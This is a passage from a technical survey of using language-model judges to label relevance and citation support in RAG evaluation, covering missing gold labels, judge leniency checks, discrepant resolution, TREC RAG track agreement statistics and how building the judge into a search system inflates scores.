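|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching on the latest message | 0.18 | 72% | 28% | 0.68 |
| Word matching on the whole conversation | 0.44 | 35% | 45% | 0.44 |
| Word matching with expanded queries | 0.55 | 23% | 68% | 0.18 |
| The same plus search by meaning | 0.59 | 18% | 72% | 0.10 |

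For the strongest system, phi-4 labels 72% of the contexts that supposedly call for declining to answer as containing the answer. It labels only about 8% as clearly lacking the answer and the rest as partial. Precision falls from 0.72 to 0.28 if partial contexts count as lacking the answer, and falls further if they don't.

### How much of the fall comes from prevalence

A better search system leaves fewer contexts without the answer. The weakest system left 386 and the strongest left 42, so precision would have fallen even if the shortcut had worked just as well. The next table separates the two effects, using approximate figures calculated from the published counts and rates.

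| | Weakest system | Strongest system |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts without the answer | 386 | 42 |
| Contexts with the answer | 385 | 710 |
| Share of contexts without the answer that the shortcut flags | 97% | 30% |
| Share of contexts with the answer that it wrongly flags | 45% | 16% |
| Precision | 0.68 | 0.10 |

If the shortcut had kept its rates of 97% and 45% with the strongest system, it would have flagged about 41 contexts correctly and 320 wrongly. Its precision would have been 0.11, almost the same as the actual 0.10, so the change in prevalence accounts for nearly all of the fall in precision.

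Kochergin and Konovalov agree that prevalence matters a great deal, but they argue that the shortcut also became less informative, because Youden's J, the first rate minus the second, fell from 0.52 to 0.15. This is weaker evidence than it looks. J fell because the shortcut flagged far fewer of the contexts without the answer, about 13 of 42. In the other 29, the search had found at least one gold passage, but phi-4 still labeled the answer as missing. Some of those contexts may have needed a second gold passage. But phi-4 also answered "no" for 59 of the 858 contexts made up of the gold passages themselves, so errors by phi-4, or gold passages that don't support the reference answer, could explain the fall in J.

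The shortcut is a poor way to score a strong system because it penalises many correct answers, whether the cause is prevalence or something else.

### Was the judge too lenient?

All of these figures depend on phi-4. If it gave documents credit just for being on topic, a strong search system would appear to have found answers when it had found only related documents. Kochergin and Konovalov ran several checks for this.

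Some contexts without a gold passage contain a near-copy of one, stored under a different identifier. The shortcut is wrong about these contexts however a judge labels them. They make up 1.6% of the no-gold contexts for the weakest system, and 16.4% and 9.5% for the two strongest. The problem is therefore not only in phi-4's labels, but these near-copies account for only a small part of the 72%.

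Another check paired each question with documents that the search had found for a different conversation in the same subject area. The judge phi-4 labelled 4.1% of these contexts as containing the answer, and a second judge, Qwen3-14B, labelled none. Allowing for phi-4's error rate lowers the share of no-gold contexts with the answer from 72% to 70% for the strongest system. This check would catch a judge that accepts almost anything, but it could miss one that wrongly accepts only documents that are about the question but don't answer it, which are the main concern.

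MTRAG, another set of conversations, provides evidence on such documents because its annotators recorded which passages they had read and rejected. Judging one passage at a time, phi-4 labelled 59% of the gold passages and 8% of the rejected ones "yes", so it probably isn't lenient towards plausible passages in general. But a context has five documents, and if each had an independent 8% chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 34%. The errors probably aren't independent, and phi-4 judged whole contexts in the main test, so the real figure may be much lower. The check also covers few of the disputed passages. For the system with the best ranking score on MTRAG, phi-4 judged that 109 contexts without a gold passage contained the answer. Only one of these relied entirely on passages that people had rejected, while 56 relied on passages that no annotator had seen for that turn.

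If the disputed contexts contain the answer, a RAG system should be able to use them. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered correctly with 62% to 67% of them, compared with 23% to 30% of the no-gold contexts that phi-4 had rejected. These figures were nearly the same whether the answers were graded by phi-4 or by a model that had not labelled any contexts. A gap this large would be surprising if phi-4 had accepted documents only for being on topic. The results also suggest that phi-4 was sometimes too strict, since about a quarter of the contexts it rejected led to correct answers. Without documents, Qwen3-4B answered only 1% of the disputed questions correctly, but it had been instructed to decline in that situation, so it may have been able to answer more. The test left out the strongest of the four search systems.

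In the last check, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 250 contexts without seeing the official label or the name of the search system. One run judged each context as a whole and another went claim by claim. They agreed on 97% of contexts, and a third run settled the rest. By these labels, precision fell from 0.70 to 0.21, so a quirk of phi-4 is unlikely to have caused the decline. But no person took part in the audit, and the 97% agreement shows only that one model is consistent with itself. Every judge also saw the same reference answer, and Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different companies can share many errors, so leniency common to all of them would go undetected. Claude Sonnet 5, which is related to the auditing model, had also written the expanded queries for the two strongest search systems. The audit covered only 50 no-gold contexts per system, so its precision figures are uncertain.

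Four smaller open models all showed the decline, but they are unreliable for measuring its size because they answered "yes" for 7% to 31% of the contexts from other conversations. SmolLM3-3B had the highest rate.

Most of the disputed answers came from documents closely tied to the conversation. With the third search system, 41% were in hard negatives, which are passages included in the dataset because they resemble the question but supposedly don't answer it. Another 19% were in gold passages for a different turn, 14% in near-copies of gold passages and 13% in other parts of a gold page. Such documents are likely to contain real answers, but also text that is on topic and doesn't answer the question. When Kochergin and Konovalov excluded every disputed context of this kind, precision still fell from 0.89 to 0.45.

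Precision fell from 0.72 to 0.50 on MTRAG, which has human labels and no hard negatives. The problem is therefore not limited to RECOR, though it may be worse there. The search systems on MTRAG covered a narrower range of quality, with nDCG between 0.18 and 0.42.

#### What the missing labels change

Kochergin and Konovalov listed 258 comparisons that someone testing these systems might report, such as which model declines more often when the answer is missing. Replacing the shortcut with phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 comparisons, including 13 that reversed direction. Replacing phi-4's labels with Qwen3-14B's changed 25 and reversed none. Having a judge read the documents therefore affected the comparisons more than which of the two judges was used.

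The shortcut also made the search system's own scores look like the best way to detect a missing answer, although those scores are computed without checking whether the documents answer the question. They predict well whether the search found a gold passage, which is all that the shortcut records. Under phi-4's labels, the answering model's own estimate did better than the search scores, but its lead wasn't statistically significant with the two strongest search systems.

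For tests of this kind, Kochergin and Konovalov recommend using judges from more than one model family to label each context by its content. They also recommend first testing each judge on contexts from other conversations and checking it against human labels where they exist.

### Relabelling training data

Missing labels can also damage the search system. Developers often train a search model to rank a gold passage above hard negatives. If a hard negative contains the answer, the model learns to rank a good passage too low. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used open language models to find and correct such mistakes in seven training datasets.

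From each passage, the language model copies any text that helps answer the question. It then ranks these snippets by how directly they answer it. A hard negative becomes a positive example if its snippet ranks above the gold passage's. It is dropped from training if its snippet ranks lower, and stays a negative if it has no snippet.

Some of the published examples are clear errors. For the question "what are normal numbers for glaucoma", the gold passage gives a normal eye pressure of 12 to 21, and two supposed negatives give almost the same range, 10 to 21. In another, the gold passage says that Congress adopted the Pledge of Allegiance in 1942, and the supposed negative gives the full date.

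To check the relabelling, two people independently read 500 pairs of a question and a hard negative without seeing the model's labels, then settled their differences by discussion. Kappa between their final labels and the model's was 0.31 for Qwen3-8B, 0.34 for Qwen3-14B and 0.37 for Qwen3-32B. The passages were hard by design, since all had been mined for their closeness to the question, and Choi and colleagues chose questions for which the model had relabelled at least one negative. They don't report how often the two people agreed before their discussion, so the figures can't show how far the model falls short of a person. The check is still better evidence than Benescu and de Jong's re-reading because it was blind.

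The table shows how trusting a weak judge over the original labels affects training. It gives the average number of changes per question, out of ten hard negatives, and the resulting search quality across 16 test datasets.

| Model that relabelled the data | Negatives made positive | Negatives dropped | nDCG, first ten results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0.501 |
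| Qwen3-32B | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.521 |

The 8-billion-parameter model found some kind of answer in seven of every ten hard negatives, and training on its labels made search slightly worse. The larger model changed the labels of about half as many, and training on those labels improved search a little. Having the larger model copy out the answer first also seems to have helped, since search quality was lower, at 0.516, when it ranked whole passages instead. All of these differences are small, and the test datasets may also have missing labels.

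### Re-reading only the disagreements

Medical researchers use the term "discrepant resolution" for fixing a doubtful reference by re-checking the cases where it disagrees with the test, which here would mean having someone re-read the cases where the judge and the expert disagree. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests in the United States, advises against using it to revise results.

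In the guidance's example, a new test and an imperfect older test agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A reliable third test is used on the nine disagreements and agrees with the new test on eight of them. If researchers then correct the older test's results, agreement rises to 99.5%. It could not have fallen, because nobody rechecked the patients on whom the two tests had agreed. The FDA notes that settling the disagreements by flipping a coin would also raise agreement. In this example, agreement would rise to about 98% on average.

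Using the third test on all 220 patients shows that the other two gave the same wrong result for seven. The new test detects 44 of the 51 patients who have the condition, or 86%, whereas the corrected table suggests 98%. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, also advises against this kind of correction because it gives biased estimates.

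Studies of language models have used similar methods. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two computer scientists reviewed up to 100 disputed labels for made-up content in model answers. They could see the original label, which came with no reasons, and the reasons two models had given for their verdicts. This gives the models an advantage. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical text, people re-read 834 sections, 95% of which were disagreements. Re-reading mostly disagreements is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it can't show how common mistakes are among the sections on which everyone agreed.

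People who re-read answers without seeing the labels can still side with the models. For *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people re-read 240 answers from a test of factual accuracy in this way, including a control sample that both judges, Jev and GPT-6, had labelled correctly. Correcting the reference labels reduced Jev's errors from 30 to 10 and GPT-6's from 32 to 4, which put GPT-6 ahead. Most of the apparent errors were therefore faults in the reference labels. For *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), an independent person who re-judged disputed citations also agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor, some of whose errors came from careless reading.

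### A procedure for re-reading blind

Benescu and de Jong suggest that trained annotators compare the existing label with the model's and decide which is correct, perhaps with access to the model's reasoning. This would encourage annotators to defer to whichever label has the better explanation. A safer procedure has five steps.

1. Before anyone re-reads a passage, write down what counts as an answer to each question. For the airport question, for example, decide whether a passage must give a distance.
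2. Collect all the disagreements, or a random sample if there are too many. Add random samples of the passages that both sides accepted and of those that both rejected, and record what share of each group is included.
3. Remove the labels, confidence scores and explanations, and shuffle the passages. Include enough agreements that a reader can't assume a passage is disputed. Show each passage in full.
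4. Have two qualified people who didn't work on the judge grade every passage separately on the full scale. Asking which side was right would hide cases where both were wrong. A third person, also blind, settles their differences.
5. Reveal the earlier labels and publish the original table of counts beside the new one. Scale up the results from each sampled group to the size of the whole group.

The 200 pairs from the earlier worked example show why the agreements matter. The judge and the expert disagreed on 32 pairs, 26 that only the judge accepted and 6 that only the expert accepted. Suppose the new readers find that 10 of the 26 and 4 of the 6 are relevant. Suppose they also re-read half of the agreements and find that 16 of the 17 sampled pairs that both had accepted are relevant, as are 3 of the 67 that both had rejected. Doubling these counts gives estimates of 32 relevant pairs among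 the 34 that both accepted and 6 among the 134 that both rejected.

| Reference | Judge's precision | Judge's recall | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original expert labels | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Only the disagreements re-read | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Disagreements and a sample of agreements re-read | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The re-reading shows that the original labels made the judge's precision look too low. If the readers had checked only the disagreements, they would have concluded that its recall was also better than it first appeared, when it was probably worse. The estimate of 6 relevant pairs that both sides missed is uncertain because it is based on only three passages. The true number could plausibly be from 3 to 13, which would put recall between about 0.71 and 0.86. Extra reading time is therefore best spent on the passages that both sides rejected.

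## The TREC RAG tracks: labels that disagree and system rankings that agree

Re-reading disputed passages can show whose labels were right, but a developer who only wants to know which search system is better may be able to tolerate many wrong labels. TREC's RAG track tested this in 2024 by labelling search results with different amounts of help from a language model. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* reports the outcome for 77 runs (the full sets of results that systems submit) from 19 teams.

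The 301 questions came from recent Bing searches, and TREC released them only a few weeks before the deadline. The judge, GPT-4o with the UMBRELA prompt, was therefore very unlikely to have seen labels for them in training, as it might have for the older collections. Many of the questions, such as "what is vicarious trauma and how can it be coped with?", needed long answers.

### Four ways of labelling

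For 27 questions, NIST's assessors labelled every passage in the pool by hand, an average of 332 per question. For another 29, the judge first removed the passages it graded 0, and the assessors labelled the rest without seeing its grades. For a further 30, the judge removed passages in the same way, but the assessors saw its grades for the rest and could change them. With these two mixed methods, the assessors had about 40% fewer passages to read. The judge also labelled the passages for all 301 questions by itself.

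The table compares the automatic labels with each of the other three sets, using nDCG over the first 20 results. Tau for average scores measures the agreement between rankings of the runs by their average score over all the questions in the set. Tau within a question is the average of the taus calculated for each question separately.

| Labels compared with the automatic ones | Questions | Tau for average scores | Tau within a question |
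|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 27 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| Manual after filtering | 29 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Judge's grades edited by assessors | 30 | 0.867 | 0.718 |

On the 27 manual questions, the judge gave a grade of 2 or 3 to an average of 110 passages per question, compared with 84 for the assessors. Of the passages the judge graded 3, the assessors graded 263 as 3 and 384 as 2.

The judge made one of its unwarranted inferences on a question about what Marius changed in the Roman empire. One passage listed clues about an unnamed Roman, and the judge graded it 3, apparently because it identified him as Marius, while the assessor graded it 0. The one clue the study quotes describes how Marius rose to command the army, so identifying him isn't enough to answer the question. Assessors also made some odd decisions. One gave a 3 to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage for a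 question about cancer rates on the east coast.

The study concludes that automatic labels can replace manual ones for ranking systems, and that adding people to the process brings no obvious benefit. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. The study compared the automatic and manual rankings on the same 27 questions, but it had to compare the rankings from the mixed methods with a manual ranking based on different questions, because no question went through more than one of the three human processes. Changing the questions reorders some systems whatever the labels, which put the mixed methods at a disadvantage, yet their rankings still matched the manual one about as well as the automatic ranking did.

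The last column of the table is also inconclusive. Tau within a question is highest when assessors edit the judge's grades, but seeing those grades would raise agreement even if it didn't improve the labels. The study also had no budget for a second set of manual labels, so it can't show how closely two assessors would have agreed.

### How the order survives wrong labels

Suppose a judge labels the results of four search systems. As in the earlier worked example, it accepts 85% of the relevant passages and 16.25% of the irrelevant ones. The third column of the table shows the share of each system's results it would label relevant if these rates were the same for every system. The last column shows the share if systems B and D return more passages that are on topic but don't answer the question, so that the judge accepts 20% of their irrelevant results.

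| System | Relevant results | Judge's figure, equal error rates | Judge's figure, more errors on B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| B | 58% | 56.1% | 57.7% |
| C | 45% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| D | 30% | 36.9% | 39.5% |

With equal error rates, the judge's figures are wrong for every system, but the gaps only shrink and the order stays right.

In the last column, the extra errors put B ahead of A. The same increase in the error rate doesn't change D's place, because D is so far behind. The mistake would barely lower tau if there were many weak systems. With 16 more below D, all in the right order, tau would be 0.99 even though the judge had picked the wrong winner.

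### The 2025 track

In 2025, TREC replaced the short questions with requests of two or three sentences. One is about the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business, and about how equipment and training shape athletes. Language models split each request into sub-questions, which people then checked. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe a new scale based on how many sub-questions a passage covers. A passage gets a 1 if it is on the right subject but contains nothing specific, a 2 if it covers one sub-question, a 3 if it covers two or three, and a 4 if it covers four or more.

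Broader passages get higher grades on this scale, but what counts as covering a sub-question is open to disagreement. One passage that the overview gives as an example of a 4 reads like a course outline, listing athletes and subjects that "we will examine" but explaining little about most of them. Mere mentions don't count under the judge's prompt, so a judge could reasonably give this passage a lower grade. The judge is also instructed to take off one or two grades for irrelevant material, a deduction that doesn't appear in the description of the assessors' scale.

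NIST's assessors labelled passages for 22 of the 105 requests. The automatic labels came from an ensemble of models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. On those 22 requests, the 46 search runs ranked in much the same order under both sets of labels, with a tau of about 0.92 when calculated from the published nDCG scores for the first 30 results. Within single requests, the scores agreed less closely, as in 2024.

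#### A task for the judges

The 2025 track also had a task in which groups submitted relevance labels. Five groups entered 36 runs, and the best of them reached an "agreement fraction" of 0.30 to 0.34 with the assessors. The table shows five of these runs.

| Run | Agreement fraction | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, medium reasoning | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| A run from a Johns Hopkins group | 0.32 | 0.01 |
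| GPT-5 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| The organisers' ensemble | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 with sub-questions | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The fraction is unlikely to be the share of passages that got the same grade from the run and the assessors. If GPT-4.1 had matched 21% of the grades and had a plain kappa of 0.19, chance agreement would have to be (0.21 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19), or about 2.5%, which is hardly possible with five grades.

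The fraction is most likely the share of pairs of passages that the run and the assessors put in the same order. Upadhyay and colleagues write that they counted "pairwise agreement, ties, and disagreements", and they give the fraction even for two runs without a kappa, which they calculated only for labels on the 0 to 4 scale. In many pairs, both passages have the same grade and so have no order, which would keep even an excellent judge well below 1. The figure doesn't mean that the best judges were wrong about two-thirds of the passages.

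Kappa is easier to interpret, and it is low for every run. The best, 0.21, is slightly above the 0.11 to 0.19 that retrieval researchers reached in Parry and colleagues' study, which used older passages and a four-grade scale. The automatic ranking appears to be based on labels from the ensemble in the table. If so, labels with a kappa of 0.18 produced a ranking of the search runs with a tau of 0.92.

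### The order of the best systems

The rankings agree much less among the best systems, which are usually the ones a developer wants a new system to beat. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, recalculated tau for the leading runs of 2024, as ranked by the manual labels. For the top 20 it was 0.51, so the two sets of labels put about a quarter of the pairs in opposite order. The run ranked first with automatic labels was fifth with manual labels, and the run ranked first with manual labels was sixth with automatic ones.

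The 2025 scores show a similar pattern. The same ten runs lead both rankings, with the same two in first and second place, but tau within those ten is also 0.51. The runs in third to ninth place had manual scores within 0.03 of each other.

Gaps this small explain much of the reordering. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences may be noise, since the 2024 manual ranking is based on only 27 questions. Their figures do show that a tau of 0.89 over all the runs is poor evidence that the judge can pick the winner. A second group of assessors would probably have reordered the leading runs too, but nobody measured by how much, so the figures don't show that the judge is worse than another person at this task.

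Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) take this objection further in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*. Most of them work at Microsoft, which uses language-model judges in Bing. They argue that when two sets of labels give different rankings, nobody can say which is wrong without testing each against the people who did the searching. TREC's assessors didn't write the 2024 questions, so their labels are also a third party's guess at what the searcher wanted. If the assessors' labels are an uncertain reference, even a high tau with them doesn't prove that the judge is right.

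They suggest making a system worse on purpose, for example by adding passages on other subjects, and checking that its score falls. This tests a judge without anyone having to decide whose labels are correct. They also advise choosing a measure of agreement to suit its purpose. A developer comparing a system with its replacement needs a judge that detects small differences between them, while one looking for the causes of bad answers needs each label to be right. At Microsoft they use a separate measure for each purpose.

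### When a system uses the judge

The most serious objection to automatic labels is that developers can build the judge into the search system. A team that included Clarke did this deliberately in a 2024 run called uwc1. They collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 earlier attempts and had GPT-4o grade them. GPT-4o then compared the highest-graded passages in pairs to set the final order. The run ranked fifth with automatic labels and 28th with manual ones. The team used an earlier prompt from Faggioli and colleagues instead of UMBRELA, so keeping UMBRELA's prompt secret would not have prevented this.

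The score and the quality can diverge. For example, an expert and a judge label five passages for the question about how deep to plant tulip bulbs.

| Passage | Expert | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plant the bulbs 15 cm deep | Relevant | Relevant |
| Plant them at three times their own height | Relevant | Not relevant |
| Tulips like sun and good drainage | Not relevant | Relevant |
| A history of the tulip trade | Not relevant | Relevant |
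| LED bulbs save electricity | Not relevant | Not relevant |

Suppose a search system returns the two passages on depth and the one on LED bulbs as its top three. Two of the three are relevant by the expert's labels, but only one is by the judge's. The developers then add the judge as a final step that moves the passages it labels relevant to the top. The top three are now the 15 cm passage, the one on sun and drainage, and the one on the tulip trade. All three are relevant by the judge's labels, but only one is by the expert's. The system's results have got worse, but its score from the judge has tripled because the system now makes the same mistakes as the judge.

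Real systems usually benefit from this step. uwc2, another run from the same team, reordered the track's baseline results by a language model's relevance grades. It came fourth with manual labels, while the baseline came ninth. So even a developer with no intention of cheating has a good reason to use a judge in the search system.

Clarke and Dietz simulated every participant using UMBRELA to rerank its results. They reordered each 2024 run by UMBRELA's labels, then scored the reordered runs with the same labels. Among the top 60 runs, tau between the UMBRELA and manual rankings of the runs fell from about 0.84 to 0.63. Twelve reordered runs scored above 0.95 on nDCG with UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the manual labels.

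Among the top five runs, tau was −0.40, meaning that seven of the ten pairs were in the opposite order. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten pairs are very few and the runs had become very similar. The inflated scores are stronger evidence, because a developer relying on them would conclude that ranking was almost solved when people still found plenty wrong with the results.

Something like this is already happening outside simulations. One participant's account of its 2026 system, *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), has *ensemble judging* in its title. In 2025, the organisers' baseline used a Qwen3 model to order passages, and the ensemble that labelled them also included one. This doesn't seem to have helped the baseline, which came seventh with both sets of labels. Of three other runs with Qwen in their names, one moved up two places, one moved down one and one moved down three.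 Four runs are too few to rule out a small advantage, but a large one would probably have been visible.

In their paper on validity, Thomas and colleagues accept that retrieval and evaluation are fundamentally the same task, and that a measurement means little unless the evaluation does that task better than the system. Evaluation traditionally had the advantages of more time, fuller descriptions of what the searcher wanted, and human judges. Thomas and colleagues reject a ban on language-model judges because it wouldn't show whether the remaining evaluation was any good. They suggest favouring systems cheap enough to run in practice, which would exclude the most expensive judges, and improving the evaluation when scores approach the maximum.

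### Do judges favour rankers built on language models?

A judge might also favour systems built on similar models even when nobody has tried to exploit it. Balog, Metzler and Qin tested this at Google DeepMind in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), using Gemini models that newer versions have since replaced. They used several rankers built on language models to reorder the top 100 keyword-search results for TREC's 2019 and 2020 questions. They also sorted the same results by the assessors' grades to make an ideal ranking. The table gives nDCG over the first ten results for 2019.

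| Ranking | Assessors' labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Reordered by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Sorted by the assessors' grades | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In both years, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored all seven language-model rankings above the ideal ranking. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards language-model rankers.

The ideal ranking may make the bias look larger than it is. It reproduces every quirk and mistake in the assessors' labels, so it scores very well with those labels and would score lower with anyone else's, including a second assessor's. Keyword search is a fairer comparison because it uses no language model. The Gemini ranking scores 0.24 higher than keyword search with the assessors' labels, and the gap is the same with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels. A strong bias toward language-model rankers in Gemini 1.5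 Pro's labels should have widened that gap, although scores this close to 1 can't rise much further.

There is better evidence that judges favour their own family of models. On the 2020 questions, a ranker built on the open model FLAN-UL2 scored slightly higher than the Gemini ranker under the assessors' labels (0.718 to 0.699), but the difference was not statistically significant. The Gemini ranker scored higher under the labels of both Gemini 1.5 judges, and the difference was significant under Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The Gemini ranker may have been better in ways that the assessors' labels didn't capture, but a developer can avoid having to settle this by using a judge from a different company.

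### Significance tests

Researchers usually also test whether the difference between two systems is statistically significant. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) checked whether GPT-4's labels lead to the same conclusions as people's. For each year of an older TREC task, assessors had labelled passages for some questions and GPT-4 had labelled them for the others. Otero and colleagues tested every pair of runs for significant differences on both sets of questions.

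The table's "missed" column gives the share of significant differences in the assessors' data that GPT-4's labels didn't confirm. The other two columns give the share of non-significant differences that became significant with GPT-4's labels. Otero and colleagues call these false positives. All the figures are for nDCG.

| Year | Missed, equal number of questions | False positives, equal number of questions | False positives, all GPT-4's questions |
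|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 17% | 42% | 67% |
| 2020 | 6% | 37% | 54% |
| 2021 | 9% | 36% | 72% |
| 2022 | 8% | 45% | 74% |
| 2023 | 7% | 67% | 94% |

The study concludes that GPT-4's labels produce far too many false positives. But the two sets of labels cover different questions, and a non-significant result doesn't mean that two systems are equally good. Suppose that every pair of systems really differs and that a test on 50 questions detects half of the differences. Assessors who label 50 questions would find significant differences in half of the pairs. If they then labelled 50 new questions, they would find significant differences in about half of the remaining pairs. By the study's definition, that is a false-positive rate of 50%, even though every label is correct.

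The higher rates in the last column have a similar explanation. GPT-4 labelled up to 618 questions a year and the assessors at most 82, and a test on more questions can detect smaller differences. Many of the differences counted as false positives may be real but too small to detect with the assessors' smaller sample.

Wrong labels can still make two equally good systems appear to differ. Suppose half of each system's results are relevant, and the judge accepts 85% of those for both systems. One system's irrelevant results are more often on topic, so the judge wrongly accepts 20% of them, compared with 16.25% of the other's. The judge's labels would then put the share of relevant results at 52.5% and 50.6%. If the difference between the systems has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, this 1.9-point gap is only 0.7 standard errors with 50 questions and looks like noise. With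 600 questions it is 2.3 standard errors, which most researchers would call significant. Cheap labels make it easy to test on more questions, which reduces random error but not consistent bias, so the false difference looks more certain.

Balog and colleagues provide cleaner evidence, because their judges and assessors labelled the same questions. On the 2019 data, two of the rankers scored 0.731 and 0.673 by the assessors' labels, a highly significant difference. By Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels they scored 0.916 and 0.881, and the difference was not significant. Balog and colleagues also made five worse versions of the ideal ranking by swapping good results with bad ones. Every difference between these six rankings was significant by the assessors' labels, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels reversed the order of three of the 15 pairs in 2019 and one in 2020. These examples show that a judge's labels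 can hide differences as well as create false ones, though they come from one family of judges and a few selected pairs.

Otero and colleagues also used a version of tau that gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. For nDCG, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.85, slightly below the 0.80 to 0.90 for ordinary tau. The drop was larger for average precision, a measure that depends on finding all the relevant passages. On this evidence, the choice of measure affects agreement at least as much as the extra weight on top systems does.

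### Filling gaps in the labels

The comparisons so far use one kind of label for all the systems. A cheaper approach is to keep the expert labels and have a judge label only the passages that nobody has read, such as those a new system finds but earlier ones missed. Rankings stay stable when labeling errors affect all systems equally, but this approach can make the errors unequal because the judge labels a larger share of the new system's passages.

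Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues tested this on 28 runs from a TREC conversational search track in *Can We Use Large Language Models to Fill Relevance Judgment Holes?* When GPT-3.5 relabelled the whole pool, its yes/no kappa with the assessors was only 0.27, but its ranking of the runs matched theirs with a tau of 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the measure. They then treated each run in turn as a new system. They removed the labels for passages that only that run had found, had a judge fill the gaps, and checked how far the run moved in the ranking.

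With GPT-3.5, the run tended to move further when more of its top ten passages had lost their labels. GPT-3.5 graded passages more generously than the assessors did, so its labels raised the score of any run that depended on them. With a Llama model, the number of missing labels made little difference, which Abbasiantaeb and colleagues attribute to Llama's closer agreement with the assessors.

We can estimate the size of the bonus from GPT-3.5's errors on a balanced sample from the same track, where it labeled 83% of the relevant passages and 29% of the irrelevant ones as relevant. The table applies these rates to three equally good systems, each with 40% relevant results.

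| Results without expert labels | Judge fills the gaps | Gaps count as not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Half | 45% | 20% |
| All | 51% | 0% |

If the judge relabelled everything, all three systems would get 51%, which is too high but doesn't favour any of them. This is why Abbasiantaeb and colleagues recommend relabelling the whole pool when a new system has many gaps. Filling only the gaps does much less damage here than the common practice of treating unread passages as not relevant. The choice is harder when there are few gaps, because relabelling the whole pool discards expert labels that are probably better than the judge's.

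Label agreement again predicted ranking quality poorly. On the balanced sample, GPT-3.5 had a yes/no kappa of 0.54, while a Llama 3 model that the researchers trained on the assessors' labels reached 0.73. But GPT-3.5 ranked the runs slightly better on nDCG over the first three results, with a tau of 0.78 versus 0.76.

Researchers who have to fill in missing labels can at least measure how much the result depends on how they fill them. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) did this in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*. The track, on multilingual reports, needed 25,032 labels for whether cited documents supported a report's sentences, but an administrative error left 7,961 of them missing, and GPT-5 mini filled them in. Lawrie and colleagues then scored the runs twice more, once with every missing label set to positive and once with every one set to negative. On the track's main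 score, the ranking with GPT-5 mini's labels had a tau of 0.77 with the all-positive ranking and 0.999 with the all-negative one. GPT-5 mini had therefore rejected so many citations that the ranking was almost the same as if it had rejected them all.

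## Judging answers: support from a cited passage and match with a reference answer

For the RAGTIME track, GPT-5 mini filled in labels for whether citations supported an answer, not whether search results were relevant. Developers also judge answers by comparing them with a reference answer.

### Whether the citation supports the sentence

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on answers from 45 runs. Each judgement covered one sentence and the first passage it cited. "Full support" means that the passage backs all the information in the sentence, "partial support" some of it, and "no support" none of it.

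For 22 questions, the assessors graded 6,742 sentences without seeing the model's labels. The table gives the share of sentences in each combination.

| Assessor's grade | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Partial support | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Full support | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

GPT-4o and the human assessors gave the same grade to 56% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.33. GPT-4o gave a higher grade on 31% and a lower grade on 13%. When an assessor found no support, GPT-4o agreed 39% of the time and most often chose "partial" instead.

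Thakur and colleagues read some of the disagreements between GPT-4o and the human assessors. GPT-4o sometimes rated a sentence as partly supported when it shared only a theme with the passage, which is the same mistake that relevance judges make with passages on the right topic. It also treated police and security specialists as the same thing, and it missed unsupported claims at the end of a sentence. The assessors overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also occasionally rated a sentence as fully supported when the passage didn't support it at all, perhaps because they already knew it was true.

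In one printed example, the answer says that Taylor Swift became less naive and more discerning about romance as she matured, and the passage quotes a source who calls her "way less naive" after a break-up. The assessor graded this as no support. GPT-4o graded it as partial support, which fits the definition better.

An independent person then regraded 537 of the disagreements. On those from the 22 questions, this person matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the original assessor 31%. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4o is a reliable alternative to an assessor, but it may partly reflect a difference in leniency. Across the disputed sentences, the independent person chose full support half the time, GPT-4o chose partial support about half the time, and the original assessors chose no support 47% of the time. A lenient person will tend to agree with the more lenient of two labels,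 whichever is right. A second independent person would have helped to settle this.

### When assessors edit the model's labels

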